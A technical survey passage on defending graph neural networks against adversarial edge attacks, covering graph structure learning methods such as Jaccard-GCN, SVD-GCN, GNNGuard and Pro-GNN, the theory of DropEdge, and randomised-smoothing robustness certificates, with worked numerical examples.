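NeuralSparse and PTDNet learn which edges to keep mainly from the classification loss. Other methods assume that a clean graph has certain properties, such as linked nodes sharing features, and change the graph to fit. Jaccard-GCN, SVD-GCN and GNNGuard do this with largely fixed rules. Pro-GNN and similar methods estimate the whole adjacency matrix along with the classifier, so they can add edges as well as remove them. Researchers call this graph structure learning.

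### Jaccard-GCN: deleting edges between dissimilar nodes

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*, arrived at their rule by attacking a single paper in Cora-ML with Nettack. A GCN trained on the altered graph gave the paper the wrong topic with a confidence of 0.998. They then repeated the training, learning the edge weights too. The GCN now chose the right topic with a confidence of 0.912, and most of the edges to papers with no words in common ended up with low weights. Wu and colleagues concluded that they could skip the extra training and delete such edges beforehand.

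Their measure is the Jaccard similarity, the number of features that both nodes have divided by the number that at least one of them has:

$$J_{u,v} = \frac{M_{11}}{M_{01}+M_{10}+M_{11}}.$$

Here $M_{11}$ counts the features present in both nodes, $M_{10}$ those only in $u$, and $M_{01}$ those only in $v$. Suppose the vocabulary has eight words, and the lists for two papers are

- $u$: 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1
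- $v$: 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0

Both papers contain the first and fourth words. Only $u$ contains the second and eighth, and only $v$ contains the fifth, so the similarity is $2/(1+2+2) = 0.4$. A third paper with only the third and sixth words would have a similarity of 0 to $u$, so Jaccard-GCN would delete an edge between them. Words missing from both papers don't count, because with 1,433 words in the vocabulary, almost any two papers would otherwise look alike.

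Jaccard-GCN computes this number for every existing edge, deletes the edges that score 0 (or fall below a small threshold), and trains an ordinary GCN on the remaining graph. The procedure added 7.5 seconds to training on Cora-ML. It can't restore an edge that an attacker has deleted.

The rule is lenient because similarities are low even between related papers. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, Nettack removed a link with a similarity of 0.113 because the two papers were alike by this standard, and added two links with a similarity of 0. If two papers have 18 words each and share one, their similarity is 1/35, or about 0.03, so a threshold of 0 would keep a link between them. An attacker who knows the rule can therefore look for papers on other topics that share a word or two with the target. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that successful attacks on Jaccard-GCN linked nodes with some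 features in common, but these links joined different classes as often as those from attacks on a plain GCN.

### SVD-GCN: keeping the main patterns

SVD-GCN works on the whole adjacency matrix. The singular value decomposition writes a matrix as a sum of simple patterns, $A = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^{\top}$, where the singular value $\sigma_i$ is the strength of each pattern. In *All You Need Is Low (Rank)*, Entezari, Al-Sayouri and colleagues (2020) keep only the $r$ strongest patterns and train a GCN on the result. They do the same to the feature matrix, and found that $r = 10$ worked best.

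They reason that communities and other broad structures produce large singular values, while a few planted edges produce small ones. Nettack can make $d+2$ changes when it attacks a target with $d$ links. If all of them are to edges at the target, the change to the matrix is a star, whose largest singular value is $\sqrt{d+2}$. For a target with seven links, this is 3. If the graph's tenth singular value is larger than that, the attack should be among the discarded patterns. Entezari and colleagues estimate that only about 0.13% of Citeseer's nodes have enough links for an attack on them to exceed this limit.

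This argument has two weaknesses. The patterns of an attacked matrix are not just those of the clean matrix plus those of the attack, so part of a planted edge can end up in a pattern that the method keeps. The genuine links of an ordinary node also form a small star, and the method cannot tell them from planted ones. It is therefore likely to lose some accuracy on clean graphs. On Cora-ML, the share of correctly classified target nodes fell from 82% to 76% without any attack. Deng, Li and colleagues (2022) found in *GARNET* that accuracy on the clean Cora graph rose as they kept more singular values.

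The two triangles used earlier to illustrate PTDNet's rank penalty, with self-loops and one edge between them, show what the approximation does. With $r = 2$, the links inside each triangle keep weights of 0.97 to 1.00, while the edge between the triangles drops from 1 to 0.56. Of the other eight pairs between the triangles, none of which had a link before, four now have a weight of 0.21 and four a weight of −0.11. The approximation therefore weakens the suspicious edge without removing it, and it connects every pair of nodes. On a real graph, nearly every pair gets a nonzero weight, sometimes a negative one, so the matrix is dense.

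### GNNGuard: reweighting edges inside each layer

Zhang and Zitnik (2020), in *GNNGuard*, move the comparison of neighbours into the GNN itself. Each layer takes the following steps:

1. It computes the cosine similarity $s_{uv}$ between the current representations of every two linked nodes. This is 1 if the two lists of numbers are proportional and 0 if they have nothing in common.
2. It turns the similarities around node $u$ into weights. If $N_u$ neighbours have a similarity other than 0, then $u$ itself gets $1/(N_u+1)$, and its neighbours share the rest in proportion to their similarity.
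3. A small learned function takes the weights that an edge has at its two ends, and the layer deletes the edge if the output is below a threshold.
4. It blends the resulting weights $\hat\alpha^{k}_{uv}$ with those of the previous layer, $\omega^{k}_{uv} = \beta\,\omega^{k-1}_{uv} + (1-\beta)\,\hat{\alpha}^{k}_{uv}$, where training sets $\beta$. This keeps the graph from changing abruptly between layers.

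Suppose a node has three neighbours with similarities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0. Two similarities are above 0, so the node itself gets a weight of 1/3 and the neighbours get 0.44, 0.22 and 0. A plain average would give the node and each neighbour a weight of 0.25.

As in NeuralSparse, the weights are relative. If a node has two neighbours, each gets a third of the total weight whether their similarities are both 0.9 or both 0.02. The pruning step doesn't correct this, because it uses the relative weights. A node whose links are all equally bad can therefore keep them at full strength, unless the weights at the other ends of those links are low enough to trigger pruning.

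GNNGuard works with many kinds of GNN and considers only existing edges. In tests on an attacked version of ogbn-arxiv, a large citation graph of computer-science papers, leaving out the pruning step lowered accuracy more than leaving out the memory of the previous layer.

### Pro-GNN

Fixed rules clean the graph without checking whether the result helps the classifier. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Graph Structure Learning for Robust Graph Neural Networks*, combine several ideas about sound graphs with the classification loss in one objective. They had observed that Metattack raises the rank of the adjacency matrix, enlarges its singular values and tends to link nodes with different features. Their method, Pro-GNN, looks for a new matrix $S$ that reverses these changes while staying close to the observed graph $A$:

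$$\min_{S,\,\theta}\; \|A-S\|_F^2 + \alpha\|S\|_1 + \beta\|S\|_* + \lambda\,\mathrm{tr}(X^{\top}\hat{L}X) + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{GNN}(\theta,S,X,Y).$$

$S$ has to be symmetric with entries between 0 and 1, $\theta$ stands for the GNN's weights, and the user sets $\alpha$, $\beta$, $\lambda$ and $\gamma$. The terms do the following:

- **Closeness to the observed graph.** $\|A-S\|_F^2$ adds up the squared differences between the two matrices. Deleting an edge costs 2, since the edge has two entries in the matrix, but halving its weight costs only 0.5. This favours many small changes over a few large ones.
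- **Sparsity.** $\|S\|_1$ is the sum of all the entries' absolute values. It makes every edge cost something and pushes weak ones to exactly 0.
- **Low rank.** $\|S\|_*$ is the nuclear norm, which PTDNet also penalises to discourage links between communities.
- **Feature smoothness.** $\mathrm{tr}(X^{\top}\hat{L}X)$ equals $\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} S_{ij}\,\|x_i/\sqrt{d_i} - x_j/\sqrt{d_j}\|^2$, where $x_i$ holds the features of node $i$ and $d_i$ is its degree in the new graph. A strong edge between nodes with different features makes the sum large.
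- **Classification loss.** $\mathcal{L}_{GNN}$ is the GNN's error on the labelled nodes when it runs on $S$.

Feature smoothness and Jaccard similarity can rank edges differently. With 0/1 features, and ignoring the scaling by degree, the squared distance between two papers is the number of words that only one of them contains. It is 3 for the papers $u$ and $v$ above. Two papers with one word each and no shared words have a squared distance of 2 and a Jaccard similarity of 0. Two papers with 30 words each, 20 of them shared, have a squared distance of 20 and a Jaccard similarity of 0.5. The smoothness term penalises an edge between the second pair ten times as heavily as an edge between the first, so it can favour links between short documents over links between related ones.

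Before the scaling, this term and the sparsity term can only lower edge weights, so new edges have to come mainly from the low-rank term and the classification loss.

### How Pro-GNN alternates between graph and classifier

Jin and colleagues update the graph and the GNN in turn. They start with $S = A$ and random GNN weights, and then repeat these steps:

1. Move $S$ a small step in the direction that lowers the closeness, smoothness and classification terms, with the GNN fixed.
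2. Compute the singular value decomposition of $S$, subtract $\eta\beta$ from every singular value, set any negative results to 0, and put the matrix back together. Here $\eta$ is the step size.
3. Subtract $\eta\alpha$ from the size of every entry of $S$, and set entries smaller than that to 0.
4. Average $S$ with its transpose to make it symmetric, and clip its entries to the range from 0 to 1.
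5. Fix $S$ and train the GNN on it for several steps.

The second and third steps, called proximal steps, handle the two norms that don't have a gradient everywhere. For the two linked triangles, the singular values are 3.41, 2.73, 0.73 and 0.59. Subtracting 0.6 and setting negative results to 0 leaves 2.81, 2.13, 0.13 and 0. Pro-GNN shrinks every pattern a little, whereas SVD-GCN makes one hard cut, and the classification loss in Pro-GNN can strengthen a useful pattern again in the next round.

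The low-rank step makes Pro-GNN slow. A full singular value decomposition of an $n \times n$ matrix takes time proportional to $n^3$, and the low-rank step generally fills in entries that were 0, so sparse-matrix methods can't speed up the next decomposition. Pubmed has about eight times as many nodes as the connected part of Cora that Jin and colleagues used, so each decomposition takes roughly 500 times as much work. Pro-GNN also repeats the decomposition for every update of the graph, whereas SVD-GCN does it only once. *Efficient Low-Rank GNN Defense Against Structural Attacks* (2023) also attributes Pro-GNN's heavy computation to this repeated step.

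The low-rank term seems useful. When Jin and colleagues tested each term alone on attacked versions of Cora and Citeseer, it worked better than any of the others. Joint training also mattered. A version that first cleaned the graph and then trained a GCN on it did well on Cora under heavy attack but poorly under light attack.

It is less clear how clean the learned graph is. After Metattack, planted edges in Pubmed and in Polblogs, a graph of links between political blogs, had much lower weights than genuine ones. But *GSLB*, a benchmark of 16 structure-learning methods (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023), found that Pro-GNN's graph for the unaltered Cora data linked 57% of all node pairs, compared with 0.14% in the original. Many of these links may have tiny weights, which the count doesn't reflect, but Pro-GNN clearly did much more than remove a few bad edges.

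### Learning the graph from labels: LDS, IDGL and GRCN

LDS (learning discrete structures) learns a separate probability for every possible edge by solving two nested problems, an approach called bilevel optimisation. The inner problem trains a GNN's weights on the training labels, using graphs drawn from the current probabilities. The outer problem adjusts the probabilities so that the trained GNN does better on other labelled nodes. If both problems used the same labels, the method could pick edges that merely help the GNN memorise its training nodes. Solving the inner problem fully for every change to the graph would take too long, so LDS uses an approximation.

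LDS assumes only that good edges improve predictions, so it has to learn a separate unknown for each pair of nodes. Cora has about 3.7 million pairs and, in the standard set-up, 140 training labels. In a two-layer GCN, an edge affects the loss only if one of its ends is a labelled node or a neighbour of one, apart from small effects through node degrees. The labels therefore provide almost no information about other edges.

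IDGL and GRCN avoid this by calculating edge weights from node representations, so one set of learned parameters serves all pairs of nodes. IDGL alternates between linking nodes whose representations have a high cosine similarity and running a GNN on the new graph to get better representations. The assumption is that better representations lead to a better graph, and vice versa. Extra terms in the loss encourage the graph to be sparse, smooth and connected.

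The same loop can also reinforce a mistake. For example, a wrong edge might join two nodes with entirely different features, each with three other neighbours identical to itself. After one round of plain averaging over the graph, each node's representation is four parts its own features and one part the other's, so their cosine similarity rises from 0 to 8/17, or about 0.47. The wrong edge has made the two nodes look related, which then counts in favour of keeping it.

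GRCN revises the graph with a second GNN, which computes a representation for every node. The inner product of two nodes' representations gives the score for that pair. GRCN uses these scores to predict missing edges and adjust the weights of existing ones, and the main GNN then classifies the nodes on the revised graph. GRCN makes a similar assumption to IDGL but revises the graph in one pass instead of a loop. Because the second GNN runs on the original graph, bad edges can affect the scores meant to correct them.

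### Learning the graph without labels: SUBLIME and STABLE

When an attacker has poisoned the graph, even the classification loss can be an unreliable training signal, because the attacker chose the edges to distort what the GNN learns from its labels. SUBLIME and STABLE therefore use self-supervision, which takes the training signal from the data instead of from labels.

SUBLIME compares a learned graph with a reference called the anchor graph. A GNN computes each node's representation on both graphs. Contrastive learning then makes the two representations of the same node more alike and those of different nodes less alike, so the learned graph has to preserve what distinguishes each node in the anchor graph. If the data include a graph, the anchor starts from it, which means the method relies on most of the original structure being sound.

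STABLE learns node representations without labels, then refines the graph using their cosine similarity. It assumes that these representations are more reliable than the raw features or the labels.

### A recent design for weighted graphs

In some graphs the edges come with measured strengths. Wang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Weighted Graph Structure Learning with Attention Denoising for Node Classification*, worked with records of ships, where the weight of an edge is the number of times two ships came within 1.11 kilometres of each other and the label is a ship's home county. Such weights can be wrong, for instance after a network failure. Their method, EWGSL, gives the edge between $i$ and $j$ the score

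$$e_{ij} = \frac{w_{ij}}{\sum_k w_{ik}}\; a(Wh_i, Wh_j),$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the recorded weight, $h_i$ is the representation of node $i$, and $W$ and $a$ are learned. The function $a$ is an attention mechanism, which scores how relevant one node is to another. A high attention score can make up for a recorded weight that is too low.

Most attention models turn scores into weights with a softmax, which never gives exactly 0. EWGSL uses a variant called $\alpha$-entmax, which can. With $\alpha = 1.5$, the setting that worked best, the weight is $\max(0,\, e_{ij}/2 - \tau)^2$, where $\tau$ makes the weights add up to 1. For the scores of 2, 1 and −1 from the NeuralSparse example, 1.5-entmax gives weights of 0.83, 0.17 and 0, which removes the third edge. Training can still use gradients for the other two. A contrastive term in the loss pulls nodes with the same label together and pushes nodes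 with different labels apart.

EWGSL prunes edges but doesn't add new ones. It assumes that frequent contact and relevant features indicate that two nodes share a class. On an unweighted graph, the recorded weights are all equal, so only the attention scores can help to tell a node's good neighbours from its bad ones.

### When the assumptions fail

| Method | What supplies the signal | What marks a good edge | Can add edges |
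|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard-GCN | Raw features | The two nodes share at least some features | No |
| SVD-GCN | The graph's strongest patterns | It fits the broad structure of the graph | Yes, as weak links |
| GNNGuard | Representations in each layer | The two nodes are similar compared with other neighbours | No |
| Pro-GNN | Graph structure, features and labels | It fits a sparse, low-rank graph with smooth features and helps classification | Yes |
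| LDS | Labels | It improves predictions on held-out labelled nodes | Yes |
| IDGL | Labels, through representations refined in a loop | The two nodes have similar representations | Yes |
| GRCN | Labels, through a second GNN | The second GNN gives the pair a high score | Yes |
| SUBLIME | Agreement with an anchor graph | It preserves what distinguishes each node | Yes |
| STABLE | Self-supervised representations | The two nodes have similar representations | Yes |
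| EWGSL | Recorded weights, attention and labels | The recorded weight and the attention score are high | No |

**Uninformative features.** Polblogs has no node features, so researchers usually give each blog a single feature of its own. Any two blogs then have a Jaccard similarity of 0, and Jaccard-GCN would delete every edge. Jin and colleagues therefore left Jaccard-GCN out of their tests on this graph and ran Pro-GNN without the smoothness term. SVD-GCN can still clean the adjacency matrix because it doesn't compare features. When Li and colleagues set only some of the features in Cora and Citeseer to 0, chosen at random, most structure-learning methods still performed fairly well, including methods that compare features. Pro-GNN was among the more stable, probably because it adjusts the adjacency matrix directly.

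**Scarce labels.** Li and colleagues found that structure learning did especially well with few labels per class. GRCN, IDGL and SUBLIME beat two methods known to perform well with so few labels. A possible reason is that the learned graphs are denser, which lets information from each labelled node reach more of the others. The test left out Pro-GNN and LDS, and LDS should suffer most from scarce labels because they are its only guide. GRCN and IDGL share their learned weights across all pairs and SUBLIME doesn't need labels, so the result gives little evidence about methods that learn a separate number for every pair.

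On a heterophilic graph, a rule that favours similar neighbours can remove informative edges. Deng and colleagues tested this on Chameleon with GPRGNN, a GNN that can adapt to heterophily. Without any attack, accuracy was 71.5% with no defence, 64.9% with GNNGuard, 62.1% with the low-rank approximation and 58.8% with Pro-GNN. They attribute the lower accuracy to Pro-GNN's preference for similar neighbours and to the negative weights that the low-rank approximation creates.

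Zhang and Zitnik had proposed a version of GNNGuard for such graphs. It compares the small patterns of links around each node, such as triangles and stars, instead of the nodes' features. It worked on synthetic graphs in which a node's label was its structural role. Deng and colleagues suggest that it failed on real graphs because attacks distort these patterns, but that can't explain why it lost accuracy on the clean graph. More likely, the classes in Chameleon don't correspond to structural roles in the same way.

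Methods that relearn the graph can outperform a plain GCN under heterophily, but they should also be compared with a network that uses no edges. On Wisconsin, a graph of 251 university web pages, SUBLIME reached 78.8% in Li and colleagues' tests, while a plain GCN reached 57.5%. A network that used no edges reached 84.7%, so SUBLIME may have gained mostly by reducing the influence of the original edges.

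Li and colleagues also measured homophily, the share of edges that join nodes with the same label, in the graphs that the methods learned for Cora. It fell in every case, from 81% in the original graph to 75% for LDS, 59% for GRCN and 52% for STABLE. IDGL and SUBLIME linked every pair of nodes, which gives 18%, the share of all node pairs in Cora that have the same label. Removing mainly cross-label edges would have raised homophily, so these results don't support the idea that structure learning mainly removes noise. However, the measure counts weak and strong edges equally, so the methods may still have given cross-label edges less weight.

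### The cost of considering every pair

A graph with $n$ nodes has about $n^2/2$ possible edges, and a full adjacency matrix has $n^2$ entries. The table shows how much memory one such matrix takes at four bytes per entry.

| Graph | Nodes | Edges | Entries in a full matrix | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 5,429 | 7.3 million | 29 MB |
| Pubmed | 19,717 | 44,324 | 389 million | 1.6 GB |
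| ogbn-arxiv | 169,343 | 1.2 million | 29 billion | 115 GB |
| ogbn-products | 2,449,029 | 62 million | 6 trillion | 24 TB |

Training needs several matrices of this size. Pro-GNN must hold at least $S$, its gradient and two matrices of singular vectors, which together take about 6 GB on Pubmed, not counting the GNN itself. Whether that fits in memory depends on the hardware and the backbone. Jin and colleagues ran Pro-GNN on Pubmed. Deng and colleagues ran it there with a GCN but ran out of memory with GPRGNN, and Li and colleagues also ran out of memory. On ogbn-arxiv, eight of the ten structure-learning methods that Li and colleagues tried ran out of memory.

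Jaccard-GCN, GNNGuard and EWGSL score only existing edges, so their computation grows with the number of edges. LDS, SUBLIME and STABLE need time and memory proportional to $n^2$ in their standard forms, and LDS must also retrain its GNN repeatedly. IDGL and GRCN have versions that need less computation. IDGL can compare each node with a random sample of nodes, called anchors. With 1,000 anchors, Pubmed needs about 20 million comparisons instead of 389 million. GRCN can compute all the similarities once, keep the $K$ best candidates for each node, and update only those afterwards.

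GARNET, Deng and colleagues' own method, keeps the low-rank idea but avoids the dense matrix. It computes about 50 of the graph's strongest patterns and uses them to give each node a position in space. It then links each node to its 50 or so nearest neighbours and prunes the links that contribute least to a statistical model of those positions. Any GNN can train on the resulting sparse graph. Because GARNET doesn't look for similar features, it can also be used on heterophilic graphs, and on Chameleon it avoided the large losses that the other defences caused. It took 40 minutes on ogbn-arxiv, compared with more than two hours for GNNGuard, and four hours on ogbn-products, compared with eleven.

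GARNET still depends on SVD-GCN's assumption that an attack leaves the graph's strongest patterns almost unchanged. Entezari and colleagues built an attack, LowBlow, that alters those patterns. LowBlow also changes the distribution of node degrees, which could make the attack detectable.

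## What has been proved about removing edges

Most theory on random edge dropping concerns over-smoothing. The proofs about bad edges apply to a different procedure, which also deletes edges at test time and takes a vote among the predictions made on many thinned copies of the graph.

### DropEdge's theorem on over-smoothing

With enough layers, the node representations of a GCN on a connected graph end up differing only by the nodes' degrees. If the graph has several disconnected parts, called components, they also depend on which component a node is in. These limiting representations form a subspace $\mathcal{M}$ with one dimension per component. Rong and colleagues define over-smoothing as the point after which the representations stay within a small distance $\epsilon$ of $\mathcal{M}$.

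The speed depends on $\lambda$, the size of the largest eigenvalue of the GCN's normalised adjacency matrix after those equal to 1. Each layer multiplies the distance to $\mathcal{M}$ by at most $s\lambda$, where $s$ is the largest singular value of any layer's weight matrix. If the input features $X$ start at a distance $d_{\mathcal{M}}(X)$, over-smoothing must have set in by layer

$$\hat{l} = \left\lceil \frac{\log\left(\epsilon/d_{\mathcal{M}}(X)\right)}{\log(s\lambda)} \right\rceil.$$

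A $\lambda$ close to 1 means slow mixing and a large $\hat{l}$. Theorem 1 states that "after sufficient edges removed", at least one of two things is true. Either $\hat{l}$ is at least as large as before, or $\mathcal{M}$ has more dimensions, so that less information is lost in the limit. The proof treats the graph as an electrical network in which every edge is a resistor of one unit:

1. Let $R_{st}$ be the total resistance between nodes $s$ and $t$, and let $d_s$ and $d_t$ be their degrees. A known result on random walks gives $\lambda \ge 1 - \frac{d_s+d_t}{d_s\,d_t\,R_{st}}$.
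2. Removing an edge can't lower $R_{st}$. If the edge doesn't touch $s$ or $t$, the right-hand side therefore stays the same or rises.
3. After enough removals, $s$ and $t$ lie in separate components. $R_{st}$ is then infinite and the right-hand side reaches 1.
4. The split adds a component, and so a dimension to $\mathcal{M}$.

Once the graph has split, the second alternative in the theorem holds automatically. Before that, the proof shows only that a lower bound on $\lambda$ doesn't fall, and $\lambda$ itself can still fall. For example, $\lambda$ is 0.56 in a graph of four nodes where $c$ is linked to $a$, $b$ and $d$, and $a$ is linked to $b$. Deleting the link between $a$ and $b$ lowers $\lambda$ to 0.50, although the graph remains connected, because that link had made $a$ and $b$ a small cluster that mixed slowly with the rest. With $s = 1$ and $\epsilon$ at 1% of the starting distance,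 $\hat{l}$ drops from 9 layers to 7.

Even a higher $\hat{l}$ would not prove that over-smoothing comes later, because $\hat{l}$ is only an upper limit on the layer at which it occurs. The proof also assumes that the weights start with $s \le 1$. Training can push $s$ higher, and if $s\lambda$ exceeds 1 the formula no longer gives a limit.

The second alternative is a doubtful benefit. At a drop rate of 0.8, a node with four links loses all of them in about 41% of epochs ($0.8^4$). It then forms its own component, which is less information loss by the theorem's definition. A graph with no edges would be best by that measure, but on Cora a network without edges was far less accurate than a GCN.

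The proof doesn't use node labels. It would still hold if someone shuffled the papers' topic labels in Cora, so the theorem can't support a claim about removing noise or resisting attacks.

Singh, Jiang and colleagues (2025), citing Xuanyuan and colleagues, point out in *Effects of Random Edge-Dropping on Over-Squashing in Graph Neural Networks* that switching DropEdge off at test time brings over-smoothing back. Leaving it on and averaging several predictions avoids this, and did better in Xuanyuan and colleagues' tests. Singh and colleagues also report that Giraldo and colleagues showed that a graph that is easier to cut in two takes more layers to over-smooth. The same bottlenecks make over-squashing worse, so deleting an edge can reduce one problem while worsening the other.

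### Does dropping edges leave the average unchanged?

The self-loop is already a problem for Rong and colleagues' claim that DropEdge is unbiased, because its average weight rises during training. Singh and colleagues also worked out what happens to the neighbours, for a layer that takes a plain average over the node and whichever neighbours survive. For a node with four links and a drop rate of one half, the possibilities are:

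| Surviving neighbours | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/16 | 4/16 | 6/16 | 4/16 | 1/16 |
| Node's weight on itself | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/5 |

Weighting the last row by the probabilities again gives an expected self-weight of 0.39. The four neighbours share the remaining 0.61, so each neighbour's expected weight falls from 0.20 to 0.15. In general, if the expected self-weight is $w$, each of $d$ neighbours has an expected weight of $(1-w)/d$. At a drop rate of 0.8, the expected self-weight would be 0.67 and each neighbour's would be 0.08.

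Dropping edges at random lowers the average weight of all a node's neighbours equally, so it doesn't favour one neighbour over another. It shifts weight from the neighbours to the node itself, and each neighbour loses the most when the node has few links. For a node with 30 links and a drop rate of one half, a neighbour's average weight falls only from 0.032 to 0.031.

Singh and colleagues made the same calculation for three relatives of DropEdge. With four links and a rate of one half, their formulas give these values:

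| Method | What it does at random | Weight on itself | Weight on each neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dropping | Nothing | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| DropNode | Sets some nodes' representations to zero and scales up the rest | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| DropEdge | Deletes edges | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| DropAgg | Stops some nodes from receiving messages | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| DropGNN | Stops some nodes from sending or receiving messages | 0.69 | 0.08 |

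Only DropNode is unbiased in the sense that Rong and colleagues claimed for DropEdge.

### What distant nodes lose

The lower weights on neighbours compound over several layers. Singh and colleagues measure the sensitivity of node $i$ to node $j$, which is how much $i$'s final representation changes when $j$'s features change slightly. They define over-squashing as low sensitivity between distant nodes. They prove that in a linear GCN with $L$ layers, DropEdge lowers the expected sensitivity between nodes exactly $L$ links apart, and that a higher drop rate always lowers it further.

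The proof adds up all the routes from $j$ to $i$ that take $L$ steps. Each route contributes the product of the expected weights along it. When the nodes are $L$ links apart, no route can include a self-loop, so every factor is a weight on a neighbour, and dropping edges reduces all of them. If every node has four links, a drop rate of 0.5 leaves each step with 77% of its original expected weight, which compounds to 59% over two steps and 20% over six. At a drop rate of 0.8, 17% remains over two steps and 0.5% over six.

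The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The network has no nonlinear functions between its layers.
- Each layer divides by the receiving node's degree, whereas a standard GCN uses the degrees of both ends.
- Every layer draws its own sample of edges.
- Dropping has no effect on the weights that the model learns.

The third assumption doesn't match ordinary DropEdge, which uses one sample for all layers, but sharing the sample makes the loss greater. In the four-link example at a rate of one half, the average weight for each intermediate node becomes 0.13 instead of 0.15. Singh and colleagues find the same pattern by simulation for the standard GCN's weights. They extend the result to ReLU networks by assuming every route is active with the same probability. For more general GNNs, they show only that an upper bound on sensitivity falls, which is a one-sided argument like the one about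 $\hat{l}$.

The theorem does not cover nodes fewer than $L$ links apart, because some routes between them include self-loops, whose weight goes up under DropEdge. In simulations of six-layer networks on 100 molecular graphs, DropEdge increased a node's average sensitivity to itself and its direct neighbours and reduced it for nodes farther away. That should suit tasks in which nearby nodes best predict a label, and Singh and colleagues' experiments broadly support this.

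Edge dropping also reduces sensitivity to planted edges, but only during training. At test time all edges are kept, so a planted neighbour in the four-link example has its full weight of 0.20 again.

### Random deletion leaves the mix of edges unchanged

Suppose a graph has $C$ cross-label edges and $S$ same-label edges, and a method deletes a share $a$ of the first and a share $b$ of the second. The cross-label share of the remaining edges is

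$$\frac{(1-a)\,C}{(1-a)\,C+(1-b)\,S}.$$

Random deletion removes cross-label and same-label edges at the same rate on average, so the survival rates $a$ and $b$ cancel, leaving the original cross-label share, $C/(C+S)$. In Cora, 1,011 of the 5,429 edges are cross-label, or 18.6%. At a drop rate of 0.8, about 202 cross-label and 884 same-label edges survive on average, so the share is still 18.6%. The share in a single epoch typically differs from this average by about one percentage point.

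A filter that can partly distinguish cross-label edges from same-label ones does much better. If it removes 60% of the cross-label edges and 10% of the same-label ones, 404 cross-label and 3,976 same-label edges remain, and the cross-label share falls to about 9%. The filter also removes 442 same-label edges. The result depends on the ratio of the two survival rates, which is 0.4 to 0.9 here. By the same formula, NeuralSparse's pruning results on Cora imply that cross-label edges survived about a third as often as same-label ones.

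When edges are deleted at random to make many thinned copies of a graph, any small set of edges is missing from many of the copies. If a model classifies a node in thousands of these copies and returns the most common answer, a few planted edges can affect only the copies in which at least one of them survives.

### Letting thinned copies of the graph vote

Researchers first developed this procedure, called randomised smoothing, for images. It can provide a certificate, a proof that no change within a stated budget can alter a given prediction. Suppose each copy of the graph drops each edge independently with probability $p$, and the classifier predicts the leading class on a share $P_A$ of the copies and the runner-up on a share $P_B$. Suppose an attacker then adds $r$ edges anywhere in the graph.

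1. All $r$ planted edges are missing from a share $p^r$ of the copies.
2. Those copies are thinned copies of the clean graph, so their votes don't change.
3. In the worst case, every other copy switches its vote from the leading class to the runner-up. That affects a share $1-p^r$, and each switch reduces the lead by two votes.

The prediction is therefore safe if

$$P_A - P_B > 2\,(1-p^r).$$

With a deletion rate of 0.9 and votes of 95% to 5%, the lead is 0.90. Five added edges are all missing from 59% of the copies, so they can reduce the lead by at most 0.82, and the result stands. Six added edges could reduce it by up to 0.94, which is more than the lead, so the result is no longer guaranteed.

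The bound is slightly pessimistic because it assumes that all the affected copies had voted for the leading class, when 5% of them hadn't. Correcting for this gives the condition $p^r(1+P_A-P_B) > 1$, under which six added edges are also safe. Six is the most that can be certified at a deletion rate of 0.9, even with a unanimous vote, because $p^r$ must always exceed one half. The table shows the limit for other rates and how those rates affect a node with four links.

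| Deletion rate | Most added edges a unanimous vote can certify | Average links left | Copies in which the node has no links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| 0.8 | 3 | 0.8 | 41% |
| 0.9 | 6 | 0.4 | 66% |
| 0.95 | 13 | 0.2 | 81% |
| 0.99 | 68 | 0.04 | 96% |

Six edges is also Nettack's budget for a node with four neighbours. But a deletion rate of 0.9 leaves such a node without neighbours in two thirds of the copies, so most votes depend only on its own features. A network that ignored edges would be immune to any number of planted ones, so a certificate is useful only if the certified model is more accurate than such a network.

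The proof holds for any GNN and covers every possible choice of $r$ edges, including one made by an attacker who knows the defence. It applies only to evasion attacks and requires dropping edges at test time, so a model trained with DropEdge but run on the full graph gets no certificate. In practice, researchers estimate the vote shares from a finite number of random copies and use conservative bounds on them, so the certificate holds with a chosen probability, such as 99%.

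### Different rates for edges and non-edges

*Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann, 2020) was the first paper to apply randomised smoothing to GNNs. Its method deletes existing edges at one rate and adds missing ones at another. Earlier methods for binary data flipped every entry at the same rate, which ruins a sparse graph. On Cora-ML, where the average node has six edges, flipping 1% of the entries would add about 28 random edges per node.

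Adding random edges avoids the limit in the table above. Copies of the clean graph may then contain the planted edges by chance, so the proof no longer has to rely on copies that lack all of them. To calculate the guarantee, Bojchevski and colleagues group the possible copies by how many of the attacker's changes they contain. Within a group, the attack changes every copy's probability by the same factor. They then assume the worst case, in which the votes for the leading class come from the copies whose probability the attack reduces most. For $r$ changes there are only $r+1$ groups, however large the graph, whereas an earlier method could need up to about $n^4$ for a graph with $n$ nodes.

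The method can also delete edges without adding any, as in the simple bound, and it then tolerates far more removed edges than added ones. If an attacker removes $r$ edges, the thinned copies of the attacked graph match the thinned copies of the original graph in which those $r$ edges happened to be deleted, which make up a share $p^r$ of the original's copies. The leading class still wins the vote on the attacked graph if $P_A - P_B > 1-p^r$. With a deletion rate of $p = 0.9$ and vote shares of 95% and 5%, that allows 21 removals, compared with six additions.

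Bojchevski and colleagues argue that removals are often the more relevant case, even though attackers usually add edges, because a defender may see only the graph after an attack. If the vote on that graph is 95% to 5%, removing any 21 edges would leave the prediction unchanged, so up to 21 planted edges can't have altered it. An attacker can't make this certificate false, but it isn't guaranteed in advance, because the attacker may be able to narrow the vote so that no certificate is possible.

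Their table of average certified radii (the number of changes that a prediction provably withstands) covers changes to a node's features on Cora-ML, not to edges:

| Rate of deleting | Rate of adding | Deletions certified | Additions certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.01 | 9.99 | 3.38 |
| 0.8 | 0.01 | 12.65 | 4.94 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 18.66 | 2.14 |

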